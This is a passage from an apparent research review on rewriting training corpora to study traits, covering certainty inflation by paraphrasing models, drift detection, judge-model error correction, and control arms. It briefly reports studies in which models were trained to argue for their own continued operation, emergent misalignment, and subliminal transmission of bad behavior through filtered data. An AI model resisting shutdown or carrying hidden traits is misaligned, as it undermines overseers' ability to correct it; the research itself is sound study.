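| Simplify a radiology sentence for a patient | 12.5% to 26.8% |

In one example, a radiology report gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but the paraphrase presented it as the cause. Most of the models raised certainty at least 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. A small GPT model and a Llama model were exceptions. Both raised and lowered certainty about equally often on the scientific sentences, and the Llama model lowered it more often than it raised it in radiology.

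Models raise certainty more often than they lower it, and not only because tentative sentences have more room to become certain than confident ones do. Belem and colleagues compared equal numbers of tentative and confident sources. On the scientific findings, four of the five models raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the tentative sources, while the models lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the confident ones.

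The percentages are rough. When 129 people judged 240 of the pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge model matched the average human view better than a typical participant did, but it also labeled slight differences as changes. Noisy judgments could inflate the total, but they would be less likely to produce more increases than decreases, since random errors should go in both directions about equally.

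People also change the certainty of scientific findings when they rewrite them. By the same measure, 23.9% of the human-written news versions differed in certainty from their sources, about half the rate of the best model on the news task. The comparison is loose because the journalists may have had other information and aims.

These shifts could introduce a second trait into a study of warmth or simplicity. When a language model makes a corpus warmer, it may also make it more confident, and a model trained on that corpus could learn both traits. None of the checks in the first table measured certainty, so the size of the problem in those corpora is unknown. It may also vary by subject, as the lower rates for radiology suggest. *Epistemic erosion* (Nnamdi and colleagues, 2026) treats the loss of certainty information as an error separate from hallucination, the invention of facts. According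 to Kaliutau, their work shows that summaries and rewrites can shift certainty in legal text as well as clinical and scientific text.

Using a larger model helps only sometimes. On the news task, Belem and colleagues found that the error rate fell from 74.8% for the smallest Claude model they tested to 55.7% for the largest, but it hardly changed across three sizes of GPT. Explicit instructions help somewhat more consistently. Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning intact, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original certainty. Together, the three instructions reduced the average rate from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Only the instruction about certainty brought increases and decreases in certainty roughly into balance. That balance is useful in a training study, even though many sentences remain wrong, because balanced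 errors are less likely to teach a model to sound more confident.

Rewrites can also change other parts of a text's meaning despite strict instructions. Kaliutau told a Gemma model to reword passages while keeping every factual claim and qualification. Each passage contained one deliberate error, and a review of 24 rewrites found a possible further shift in meaning in 20 of them. Some of these shifts may be harmless, and the model had to reword every other sentence, which is more than many trait rewrites require.

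Two common choices in building a corpus can make the shift in certainty worse. Researchers often turn off random sampling so that the rewriter gives the same output each time, and Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty with this setting, mostly increases. Rewriting a rewrite can also increase the shift. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five successive paraphrases, although for scientific findings most of the change came in the first pass. Researchers who need several versions of a corpus can avoid this added shift by making each one directly from the source text.

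## How is content drift detected?

A researcher with thousands of rewrites can't read them all, so most of the checking is automatic. Kaliutau's example from the last section, in which "roughly 1.5 percent" becomes "exactly 1.5 percent", is a good way to compare automatic measures because the edit is tiny but makes a claim the source doesn't support. Suppose the source is "The inclusion holds roughly 1.5 percent water by weight" (an inclusion is a speck of one mineral trapped inside another). A useful check should reject a faulty rewrite that replaces "roughly" with "exactly" and accept a faithful one that says "About 1.5 percent of the inclusion's weight is water."

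### Comparing the wording

Word overlap and edit distance measure how much the rewriter changed, but not whether the changes matter. Word overlap is the share of words that two texts have in common. The faulty rewrite keeps eight of the source's nine words and the faithful one keeps five, so the faulty rewrite scores higher. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes that turn one text into the other. It has the same problem, since changing "roughly" to "exactly" takes only five edits in a sentence of 55 characters.

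The embedding scores described earlier are meant to solve this problem by comparing meaning instead of wording, but they can favor a passage with a factual error over a faithful rewrite. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tested a small embedding model on 8,327 passages, each paired with a faithful rewrite and a near-copy with one wrong detail, such as "beryllium" in place of "magnesium." The model scored the near-copy as closer to the source in 99.58% of cases. The test was harsh because the faithful rewrites were about five times as long as their sources, and the extra length lowered their scores. But the near-copies also scored higher on average in the quarter of passages whose rewrites had expanded least. Even after Adeola trained the model to prefer the faithful rewrites, it scored them higher only 29% of the time.

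Embeddings are especially poor at capturing differences in numbers, negation and hedges. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), 13 embedding models averaged 54% on a test of numerical details where guessing would score 50%. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that for 19 of 24 models, the similarity between two numbers depended more on how they were written than on their values. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may" to "may very well" in a long sentence about research grants gave a similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. According to *MindCopilot* (2026), deleting "some studies suggest" is also hard for these measures to detect, although human readers notice it.

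The "exactly" rewrite would therefore almost certainly get a very high similarity score. Low scores can flag rewrites for review, but a high score is poor evidence that a rewrite kept the original's claims. For this reason, *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026), which compares versions of mathematical training data, relies mainly on a judge model and reports embedding similarity only as a secondary check.

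### Comparing what the texts imply

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is true. Entailment models read two texts and predict whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. If S(T) is the set of situations in which text T is true, then

A entails B when S(A) ⊆ S(B)

*EQUATE* (2019), an early test of numerical reasoning, treats an approximate number as a range of plus or minus 2%. "Roughly 1.5 percent" therefore covers everything from 1.47 to 1.53 percent, while "exactly 1.5 percent" covers only that value. A faulty rewrite that changes "roughly" to "exactly" entails the source, but the source does not entail the rewrite. A check that tests only whether the rewrite entails the source would miss the error.

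A two-way entailment check rejects a rewrite unless it and the source imply each other. If the source doesn't imply the rewrite, the rewriter has added or strengthened a claim. If the rewrite doesn't imply the source, the rewriter has weakened or dropped one. Adeola cites a comparison by Babakov and colleagues in which a measure based on entailment agreed best with people's judgments of whether content had been preserved.

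However, entailment models make mistakes, and some depend on style. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) edited summaries in seven ways that kept the facts the same, including paraphrasing, simplifying and swapping in synonyms. All six automatic measures they tested, two of them built on entailment models, gave different scores to texts with the same facts. The entailment measures' scores changed moderately, mainly when an edit shortened the summary or expressed a statement as an equivalent negative. In a study of simplicity, the simplified corpus could therefore score lower because of its style, even if its content is intact.

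Many of these measures can't process a long document all at once. Mujahid and colleagues compared each summary sentence with the most similar passages in the source, kept the best score for each sentence, and averaged those scores. Averaging can hide serious errors. If one sentence in 50 is false and scores zero while the others score one, the document still gets 0.98.

In question answering, one model writes questions about a text, a second answers them from the source and from the rewrite, and the researcher compares the answers. "How much water does the inclusion hold?" might produce "1.5 percent" from both versions even if only one of them marks the figure as approximate. The researcher would see the difference only if the answers included the qualifier or a question asked whether the figure was exact. Questions about names, dates and places are easier to generate, so this method probably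 detects factual errors better than changes in certainty.

*JUDGEBERT* (2025) compared several measures with human ratings of whether legal sentences had kept their meaning. QuestEval, a question-answering measure, correlated with the ratings at −0.05, and a common embedding measure at 0.13. On an augmented version of the data, the correlations were 0.68 and 0.92, so a high published correlation may depend more on the test pairs than on the quality of the measure.

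A claim-by-claim comparison splits one text into short statements and checks each against the other text. "The inclusion contains water" would pass, but "Water makes up exactly 1.5 percent of its weight" should fail because of the word "exactly". A failed statement shows the researcher which sentence to inspect. Checking the rewrite's claims against the source finds additions, and checking the source's claims against the rewrite finds omissions. But if the splitting step drops "exactly", the check will miss the error.

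### Judge models and human raters

A judge model compares both texts and answers a question about them. It can detect that "roughly" has become "exactly", but it also has to judge whether the difference matters. A narrow question leaves less room for interpretation. For instance, Belem and colleagues asked only which of two texts expressed more certainty, which here is clearly the one with "exactly".

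Researchers usually test the other measures against human ratings. Someone comparing the two sentences about water will see the change at once, but might miss a similar change in a long, heavily reworded passage. In *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, Jangra and de Wynter (2026) collected ratings for about 10,000 source texts in ten languages. Each text had two rewrites in another writer's style, and three people rated each rewrite. The raters' agreement on factual accuracy averaged 0.79, where 1 is perfect.

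When people clearly considered one of two rewrites more accurate, the best judge models nearly always chose the same one. Their scores for individual rewrites correlated with human scores at only about 0.5, not far above the 0.41 for simple edit distance. This is partly because most rewrites were accurate, which left little variation to predict. Still, a judge that can identify the worse of two rewrites may be much less reliable at deciding whether a single rewrite is good enough to keep, as researchers must when filtering a corpus.

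### An audit with planted errors

Kaliutau tested this kind of decision directly by planting one error in each of 80 English passages and counting how many the judges approved. Forty errors affected possibility, such as "may" becoming "will"; 29 affected frequency or quantity, such as "some streams" becoming "all streams"; and 11 affected precision, as in the water example.

Four judge models compared each altered passage with its source and decided whether it preserved the meaning. They saw each change in two settings. In one, the rest of the passage stayed the same. In the other, the Gemma model reworded all the other sentences but copied the altered one word for word. The judges then assessed the reworded versions again with a short checklist that covered facts, qualifications, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and causation. It required them to reject any version with an added,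 missing or more certain claim, even if the gist was the same.

| Judge model | Approved: altered sentence only | Approved: rest of passage reworded | Approved: reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

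Every approval in the table is a mistake. On passages with a usable verdict in both settings, the false approval rate rose after the rewording by 60.0 percentage points for DeepSeek, 35.1 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 23.3 for GLM. No judge caught an error in the reworded version that it had missed in the original setting. With the checklist, the rate then fell by 76.0 points for DeepSeek, 54.5 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 24.0 for GLM.

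Some mistakes seem to come from a loose standard rather than a failure to notice the change. DeepSeek rejected a change from "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" to "We always mistake familiarity for understanding" when nothing else had changed. When the passage had also been reworded, DeepSeek approved it and described the difference as minor. In 13 of Qwen's 27 false approvals, the stated reason contained both the original word and its replacement. A checklist would help because it makes clear that small changes in certainty count.

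Gemma, which had written the rewordings, was the most lenient judge. It was also the most lenient when the passage contained only the planted edit, which it hadn't written, so the experiment can't separate leniency toward its own text from leniency in general. Using a judge that didn't write the rewordings avoids this problem.

The review mentioned earlier found possible further changes in 20 of 24 reworded passages, including one where a tentative inference about galaxies had become definite. These changes make the approvals look worse, since a careful judge had more reasons to reject the passages. They also make the checklist's success harder to interpret, because a judge may have rejected a passage for one of these changes and missed the planted one. In two of the 24, the rewording had made the planted error unclear, in one case by adding an exception to "always". If that rate holds for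 the other passages, it's too low to explain an increase of 23 to 60 points.

The study's largest gap is that nobody tested the checklist on faithful paraphrases. The only acceptable texts the judges saw were sources with a heading added. The judges approved 909 of 924 in total, but GLM with the checklist approved only 69 of 77. A judge that rejected every paraphrase could score perfectly on the planted errors and still be useless as a filter, so a researcher who adopts the checklist has to measure how many good rewrites it rejects.

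The study also used one rewriter, one annotator to choose the errors, one family of prompts and one verdict per judge for each passage. Only three of the eight comparisons met the standards Kaliutau had set in advance for completeness and control results, although filling in the missing verdicts in the least favorable way did not change the direction of any effect. The passages were chosen to contain errors, so the approval rates don't show how often ordinary rewrites contain them. An ordinary rewrite would usually reword the faulty sentence too, which could make the error harder to find.

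### Choosing a second measure

Researchers often report two measures of content drift and treat their agreement as confirmation. This works only if the measures tend to make different errors. If a judge model and an embedding score both fail to detect that a rewrite dropped the word "exactly", the second score doesn't help.

Tran (2026), in *perturber*, compared ways of detecting content drift for a tool that makes small edits to text, such as typos, changed spacing and paraphrases. A Llama model judged whether 313 pairs of texts had the same meaning. Its judgments had a rank correlation of 0.57 with embedding similarity and −0.37 with edit distance. Tran concluded that embedding similarity mostly repeats the judge's information, and paired the judge with edit distance instead. Edit distance shows whether the text changed at all, which is useful because two nearly identical texts easily pass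 the judge's test. In a trait study, it would also show if a rewriter had left many answers unchanged.

The two correlations don't differ dramatically. Embeddings share about 32% of their variation with the judge and edit distance about 14%, based on the squared correlations. The test also started from only six input texts. And a measure can be independent of the judge but still useless, as a coin toss would be.

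Jangra and de Wynter use a better test, which asks how much a new measure improves the prediction of human ratings:

gain = R²(old measure and new measure together) − R²(old measure alone)

R² is the share of variation in the ratings that the measures explain. If a judge alone explains 40% and a judge with an embedding score explains 41%, the embedding score adds one point and is nearly redundant. When people rated whether a rewrite had copied unwanted content from the text that supplied its style, an embedding measure added 20 points to the R² of judges based on open models. On most other questions, simple measures added little.

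### Did the trait change, and only the trait?

A rewrite can keep its content and still fail because it barely changed the trait. A program can easily check some traits, for example by counting swear words or calculating Flesch Reading Ease for both versions of each text. Measuring warmth requires human ratings, a judge model or a style classifier (a program trained to recognize how a text is written).

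Style classifiers can learn the topic instead of the style. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, demonstrated this with English translations of the Bible, where the same passage exists in several styles. They trained classifiers to tell translations apart and varied how many passages the translations shared in the training data, using the measure

α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

Here S is the translation and C is the passage. H(S) is the uncertainty about which translation a text comes from, and I(C; S) is how much knowing the passage reduces that uncertainty. At α = 0, each passage appears in only one translation, so its content identifies the translation. At α = 1, every passage appears in all of them, so its content doesn't indicate which translation the text comes from.

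With two translations, a classifier trained at α = 0 learned much less about style than one trained at α = 1, even though it scored higher on test data of the same kind as its training data (94.9% versus 86.7%). On test data where the translations shared all their passages, the α = 0 classifier scored 55.3%, barely better than guessing. The α = 1 classifier scored between 85.9% and 88.6% on every other kind of test data.

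Style embeddings have the same weakness. Developers often train them on the assumption that two texts by one author share a style, but those texts also tend to share subjects. To separate style from subject, *STYLEDISTANCE* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write 100 pairs of near-paraphrases for each of 40 style features, such as active and passive voice. In a test, models received a sentence and two candidates, one with the same style but different content and the other with the same content but a different style. An earlier style embedding picked the candidate with the same style 22% of the time. The paper's new versions did so 29% and 31% of the time, so they still usually picked the one with the same content.

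Rewritten corpora can avoid this problem because each source text and its rewrite share the same content. A researcher can train a classifier on such pairs and test it on new ones. The classifier might still learn to detect phrases the rewriting model often uses instead of warmth, so the plain examples should include neutral rewrites from the same model.

The researcher also has to measure the traits that were supposed to stay fixed, such as length, reading difficulty, formality and certainty. Scoring both versions of each text and averaging the differences will reveal consistent shifts that are too small to notice in a single answer. Jangra and de Wynter found style the hardest quality to score automatically. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average and 1 means doing as well as one human rater, their best single measure scored 0.43 and a combination of all their measures scored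 0.78. The combination still needs human ratings to learn from.

### Correcting for the errors a check misses

No available check catches every fault, but a researcher can estimate how many a check misses. The researcher takes rewrites that people have read closely and confirmed as faithful, and splits them into two groups. They plant one realistic error, such as a dropped condition or a stronger verb, in each rewrite in the first group and leave the second group alone. The errors go into finished rewrites because Kaliutau's results suggest that errors in otherwise unchanged text are too easy to catch. The researcher then runs the check on both groups with the same instructions as on the real corpus.

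This gives two numbers. The catch rate s is the share of faulty rewrites that the check flags, and the false alarm rate f is the share of faithful rewrites that it flags by mistake. If θ is the true share of faulty rewrites in the corpus, the share p that the check flags there should be

p = θs + (1 − θ)f

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and it has long been used for medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

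Suppose a judge flags 600 of 10,000 warm rewrites, or 6%. In the test, it catches 100 of 200 planted errors and wrongly flags 4 of 200 faithful rewrites, so s is 0.50 and f is 0.02. The corrected rate is (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.50 − 0.02), or 8.3%. About 833 rewrites are therefore faulty, and the judge caught about 417 of them. The other 183 flags were false alarms. If the researcher deletes everything flagged, the remaining 9,400 rewrites still include about 417 faulty ones, or 4.4%.

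The estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 3% to 12% by Lee and colleagues' formula. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, because nearly all the real rewrites are faithful and a small error in that rate affects thousands of them. Testing 800 faithful rewrites instead of 200, with the same rate of false alarms, would narrow the interval to about 6% to 11%. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot test to decide how to split the testing between faulty and faithful examples.

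When a judge misses many faults, the true fault rate can be much higher than the reported one. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge caught only about 20% of the known types of fault in customer-service conversations. At that catch rate, a reported fault rate of 10% could mean a true rate of about 50%, assuming no false alarms. If the judge's catch rate is unknown, a report of zero faults sets no upper limit on the true rate, because a judge that approved everything would also report zero.

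Researchers also need to measure these error rates separately for each arm. Suppose 10% of both the warm and the neutral rewrites are faulty, and the judge catches half the faults in the warm text but 80% in the neutral text. With no false alarms, it would report 5% for the warm arm and 8% for the neutral one, so the warm rewrites would look more faithful even though both arms are equally faulty. Correcting both arms with one average catch rate would enlarge the false difference. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a case when comparing two models' answers to biology questions. Using the same error rates to correct both models' results led to the wrong model being favored with high confidence.

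The method assumes that the judge catches planted errors about as often as natural ones. To test this, people can read a random sample of the rewrites the judge approved. In the example above, a sample of 200 should contain about nine faulty rewrites. If the readers find 30, the planted errors were easier to catch than the natural ones, and the true rate of drift is higher than the corrected estimate.

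## What should the rewritten data be compared with?

Suppose a researcher trains a model on a faithful set of warm answers, and the model then gets 70% of a set of factual questions right. That score alone doesn't show whether warmth did any harm. The researcher also needs the score of a model that differs only in not having learned from warm text. No available model meets that condition exactly, and each of the usual candidates also differs in some other way.

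### Five possible comparisons

The easiest comparison is with the starting model, which needs testing but no further training. If it scores 78%, the warm model is eight points worse. But the warm model has also been fine-tuned, which can make a model worse at tasks outside the training data regardless of the data's tone, so some of the eight-point drop may be unrelated to warmth.

To remove that effect, the researcher can train another copy of the starting model on the source text, so that both copies learn from the same questions and advice. If the copy trained on the source text scores 76%, the remaining difference is six points. Some of that difference may come from other changes the rewriter tends to make, such as tidying the grammar and making claims more certain.

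A neutral rewrite removes the effect of those habits. The same rewriter works on the same source text under the same procedure, but its instructions ask only for a paraphrase and leave out the part about warmth. If a model trained on neutral rewrites scores 74%, the eight points divide up like this:

78 − 70 = (78 − 76) + (76 − 74) + (74 − 70)

Further training costs two points, rewriting costs two, and the instruction to be warm costs four.

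That instruction usually makes answers longer as well as warmer. To separate the effects of length and warmth, the researcher can add a placebo edit, a change of similar size that should make no difference if the trait drives the effect. If the warm version opens with "What a good idea!", the placebo version might open with "This is a question about food." If a model trained on the placebo version scored 71%, three of the four points would come from adding a sentence and one from its warmth.

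The last option is to compare the rewritten data with data rewritten to show the opposite trait. If training on cold answers lowers accuracy as much as training on warm ones, any strong change of tone may have that effect. Some research on warmth includes a cold version of the data for this reason. The opposite trait can't replace the neutral rewrite, because if the cold model scores 76% and the warm one 70%, warmth may have lowered accuracy, coldness may have raised it, or both.

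The table shows which other explanations each comparison removes.

| Warm arm compared with | Further training on these topics | The rewriter's habits | Making an edit of this size | Other changes that come with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, untrained | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remain |
| Source text | Removed | Remain | Remains | Remain |
| Neutral rewrite | Removed | Removed | Partly removed | Remain |
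| Placebo edit | Removed | Removed if the same rewriter makes it | Removed | Remain |
| Opposite trait | Removed | Removed if the same rewriter makes it | Mostly removed | Remain, and the opposite trait may add its own |

Each comparison leaves some problem in the last column unresolved. For example, the researcher still needs the two warm versions described earlier to separate validation from friendly wording.

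### How much the baseline can change the result

In an experiment with both an untrained model and a neutral arm, the choice of which to compare against could double the apparent effect. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase 1,000 sentences about subjects like microscopes and canyons. In the trait arm, the rewriter also had a standing instruction to love a particular animal and to fill its answers with that love, while in the neutral arm it had no standing instruction. They then fine-tuned copies of the same model on 10,000 paraphrases from each arm and asked every resulting model 50 questions about its favorite animal, 200 times each.

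| Animal | Untrained model | Neutral paraphrases | Paraphrases by an animal lover | Difference between the two trained arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% | 19.1 points |
| Eagle | 13.6% | 18.9% | 30.1% | 11.1 points |
| Owl | 12.9% | 13.4% | 16.9% | 3.6 points |
| Elephant | 6.0% | 8.8% | 11.4% | 2.6 points |
| Wolf | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 2.1 points |

Training on paraphrases by an elephant lover raised the model's preference for elephants by 5.4 points over the untrained model. Neutral paraphrases alone raised it by 2.8, so using the untrained model as the baseline roughly doubles the apparent effect of the rewriter's love of elephants. Neutral paraphrasing accounts for about a third of the total increase for eagles and makes little difference for dolphins.

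Gisler and colleagues trained no model on the original sentences, so the 2.8-point effect of the neutral paraphrases could come from the rewriter's habits or from fine-tuning on the subjects they cover. The two trained arms also differ in whether the rewriter had a standing instruction, so a rewriter told to love chess would have been a closer match for the one told to love elephants.

The effects for dolphins and eagles are large, with 95% confidence intervals of 12.3 to 25.9 points and 5.4 to 16.9 points. The owl result could easily be due to chance. These intervals cover variation between questions but not between training runs, so training with another seed might give a noticeably different figure.

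Sometimes a control arm shows that comparing a model with its starting version would have been enough. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduced a benchmark for emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behavior beyond the subject of the training data. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause it. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers in place of the bad ones, using the same settings and seed. The controls were barely more misaligned than the starting models, so either comparison should give nearly the same result. Every model answered the same test questions, so the controls are also evidence that the questions themselves don't provoke bad behavior.

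These controls use the same prompts but different answers. Good and bad answers can differ in facts, tone and apparent intent at once, so the comparison shows that the answers matter but not which feature of them does. Domingues and colleagues trained each model once per dataset. They argue that using the same seed rules out training randomness as the cause of a difference, but two runs on different data can still differ by chance.

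They also measured general ability, because a model that has become worse at answering questions can look misaligned. The model with the largest increase in misaligned behavior, Ministral 3 14B, also lost 6.7 points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following.

### When a faithful paraphrase still passes on a trait

Surprisingly, training on paraphrases in the animal experiment changed a model's favorite animal even though the original sentences had no connection to dolphins. The rewriter could have caused this by adding references to the sea, so Gisler and colleagues filtered the paraphrases. A judge model scored each one for fidelity from 0 to 1, and they kept only those above 0.95. They also discarded any paraphrase that contained a word from a list related to the animal, which for dolphins included "sea" and "swim". A second judge model then rejected only about 2% of the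 paraphrases that the first had accepted, with similar rates in both arms.

Another test used sentences that insulted the animal, such as one calling a dolphin's bloated appearance "aesthetically displeasing". Training on a dolphin lover's paraphrases of these insults still raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points compared with training on neutral paraphrases of the same insults. The increase for eagles was 12.8 points. The neutral paraphrases produced no significant change from the untrained model, so frequent mentions of an animal don't explain the result.

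A few of the insults did become milder. For example, dolphins "competing violently for mates" became dolphins "passionately vying for mates". Gisler and colleagues found seven such cases among the dolphin paraphrases that the second judge had flagged, or about 0.3% of the accepted ones it checked. That seems too few to explain an 18-point effect. But they did not have people rate the paraphrases, so a slight difference in tone is hard to rule out. In the paraphrases of unrelated sentences, the dolphin lover used "enjoy" eight times and "harmony" six times, while the neutral rewriter used each word once.

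Cloud and colleagues discovered this kind of transmission in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After training on those numbers, another copy of the model chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. The effect also appeared with code and worked solutions to math problems. A model that behaved badly in general passed on its bad behavior in a similar way.

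Subliminal learning would confound a trait study in a way that nobody could detect by reading the text. An instruction to write warmly might influence small word choices throughout an answer, even ones unrelated to warmth. A model trained on the answers could pick up the rewriter's whole disposition from those choices. The neutral rewrite wouldn't contain them, so anyone comparing the two would mistake their effect for an effect of warm language. Researchers have shown subliminal learning mainly for animal preferences and similar simple traits, so how much it contributes to experiments on warmth is unknown.

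#### How the trait gets through

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer the most detailed explanation so far. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model's behavior in some direction. Blank and colleagues measured the average shift that an instruction to love cats caused in the model writing the data, called the teacher:

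v(teacher) = average of [activations with the cat instruction − activations with a neutral instruction]

They then measured the average shift that fine-tuning caused in the model trained on that data, called the student:

v(student) = average of [activations after fine-tuning − activations before fine-tuning]

The two vectors pointed in similar directions. To test whether the vector caused the effect, they kept the cat instruction but removed the vector from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote number sequences. Training on those sequences produced almost no preference for cats. Training on sequences written without the instruction but with the vector added did produce the preference. They found the same pattern in paraphrased text, using a Llama model and a preference for tigers.

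On this account, the vector makes a teacher more likely to mention cats, but it also changes the text in other ways that are specific to that model. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves these other changes. A student built from the same model can reproduce them by learning the vector, which also gives it a love of cats. This could also explain why preferences for some animals pass on more strongly than others. Across 16 animals, the more effect the vector had when added directly to the untrained model, the more strongly the student picked up the preference, with a correlation of 0.75. For the four animals where adding the vector had no effect, the student did not pick up the preference.

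The explanation is incomplete, because undoing the student's shift along the vector in the main experiments removed more than half of the acquired preference, but not always all.

#### Does the effect depend on LoRA?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect results from training with LoRA. LoRA's rank setting controls how complex a change its added matrices can make. In a Qwen model, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at much lower or higher ranks and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all of the model's weights. Blank and colleagues also found no effect when they trained all the weights of three models.

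The effect also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues used Qwen's default system prompt when training students on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model. At rank 32, the students named wolves in 50.4% of their answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

Calling subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA may be too strong. Cloud and colleagues also found it in much simpler networks, where it did not depend on LoRA. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the students in the paraphrasing experiment were trained with LoRA. Even if the effect is limited to LoRA, it could distort the results of the many trait studies that use it.

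The findings suggest two checks: retraining all of the model's weights, and testing the model under a system prompt that it didn't see in training. If the effect of the warm text survives both, subliminal learning becomes a less likely explanation. A failed check would be harder to interpret, because an ordinary learned habit can also depend on the prompt.

#### Would a different rewriter prevent it?

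If subliminal learning depends on the peculiarities of one model, choosing a rewriter from a different model family should prevent it. The evidence is mixed. Cloud and colleagues found transmission mainly between models that shared a starting point. Blank and colleagues found supporting evidence by adding vectors to one model and checking whether they helped it predict another model's text. Vectors from OLMo, an open model, helped OLMo predict its own number sequences but made it worse at predicting Qwen's.

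However, Draganov and colleagues reported in 2025 that preferences had passed between different models through ordinary language. According to Gisler and colleagues, that text still contained visible associations with the trait after filtering, so the students may have learned from its meaning. They did not themselves test transmission between different models. Using a rewriter from another model family is therefore a sensible precaution against hidden traces, but it doesn't protect against visible ones.

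A teacher's trait can also shift its students toward related traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) used 30 options in each category, such as 30 colors, and measured how much more likely each option became after training. A student of a teacher that favored emerald could shift more toward green than toward emerald. In 678 of 900 cases, the option that gained the most was not the teacher's favorite. That would happen in about 870 cases if the teacher's preference had no influence, so the preference did transfer, but a related option often gained more than the favorite. Every student started from the same model as its teacher. A rewriter with a similar trait is therefore a poor control, because its students may shift in the same direction as those in the trait arm.

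### Why every arm needs the same rewriter

Using a rewriter from another family has a drawback. Text is on-model if it was written by the model that will be trained on it, and off-model if it was written by a different model. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, compared the two using the same starting answers. They wanted to train a small Qwen model either to care about animal welfare or to argue for its own continued operation. GPT-4.1 wrote the starting answers, and then either GPT-4.1 or the small Qwen model rewrote them to make the reasons more explicit.

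The starting model scored 73% to 74% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. After training on its own rewrites, it scored 67% in the animal welfare experiment and 69% in the self-preservation experiment. After training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5, it scored between 57% and 60%. GPT-4.1's rewrites also produced a stronger trait in both experiments than the model's own rewrites did.

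The rewriter's ability doesn't seem to be the problem, since rewrites by a larger Qwen model preserved accuracy as well as the small model's own. Accuracy fell more when the small model had assigned the text a lower probability before training. But the lower-probability text also came from rewriters in other model families, so the losses could be due to unfamiliar wording or to other differences between the families. The damage wasn't general, since the two kinds of rewrite showed no clear difference on a broad test of knowledge and lowered scores on a mathematics test by similar amounts.

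Rewriting may have made the two versions differ in content, even though both began with the same answers. The trait may be stronger simply because GPT-4.1 followed the instruction better and put more about animal welfare into the text. A researcher could check this by scoring both sets of rewrites for the trait before training.

In a separate experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy changed only which model answered a fixed set of prompts. They fine-tuned a larger Qwen model on about 10,000 answers by Claude Opus, which lowered its GPQA score from 70% to 48%. When they mixed in the Qwen model's own answers to 2,956 unrelated everyday prompts, the score recovered to about 72% in one run. When they used Claude Sonnet's answers to those prompts instead, the score was 39%. Almost half of the attempts in the Sonnet run contained no readable final answer, so part of the loss came from failing to finish.

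These differences are large enough to overwhelm many trait effects. Suppose a researcher uses the student's own plain answers as the baseline and has GPT-4.1 make them warmer. The comparison would then also measure the effect of changing the rewriter, which alone lowered accuracy by roughly 7 to 12 points in the GPQA experiments, far more than the four-point effect of warmth in the example above. To avoid this, the same version of the same model should produce every arm, including the neutral and placebo arms, with the same settings and the same number of passes over the text.

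Using the same rewriter in every arm cancels out its influence only if that influence is equally strong in each. An instruction to be warm might push the text further from the student's usual way of writing than an instruction to paraphrase does. Researchers can check for this before training by measuring the student's perplexity on each arm's text, which is how poorly the student predicts that text on average.

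The instruction can matter even when the rewriter stays the same. In an experiment from *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solved about 34,000 math problems, and GPT-5.2 then refined the solutions. One instruction was to repair flaws with as few changes as possible. Another, called style-aligned refinement, was to correct errors while imitating the small model's style. The researchers trained the small model on each version and tested it on five sets of math problems.

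| Training solutions | Rewriter | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own, nearly unedited | Light cleanup only | 37.06% |
| Refined in the usual way | GPT-5.2 | 34.06% |
| Refined in the model's own style | GPT-5.2 | 38.21% |
| Refined in the model's own style | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 39.12% |

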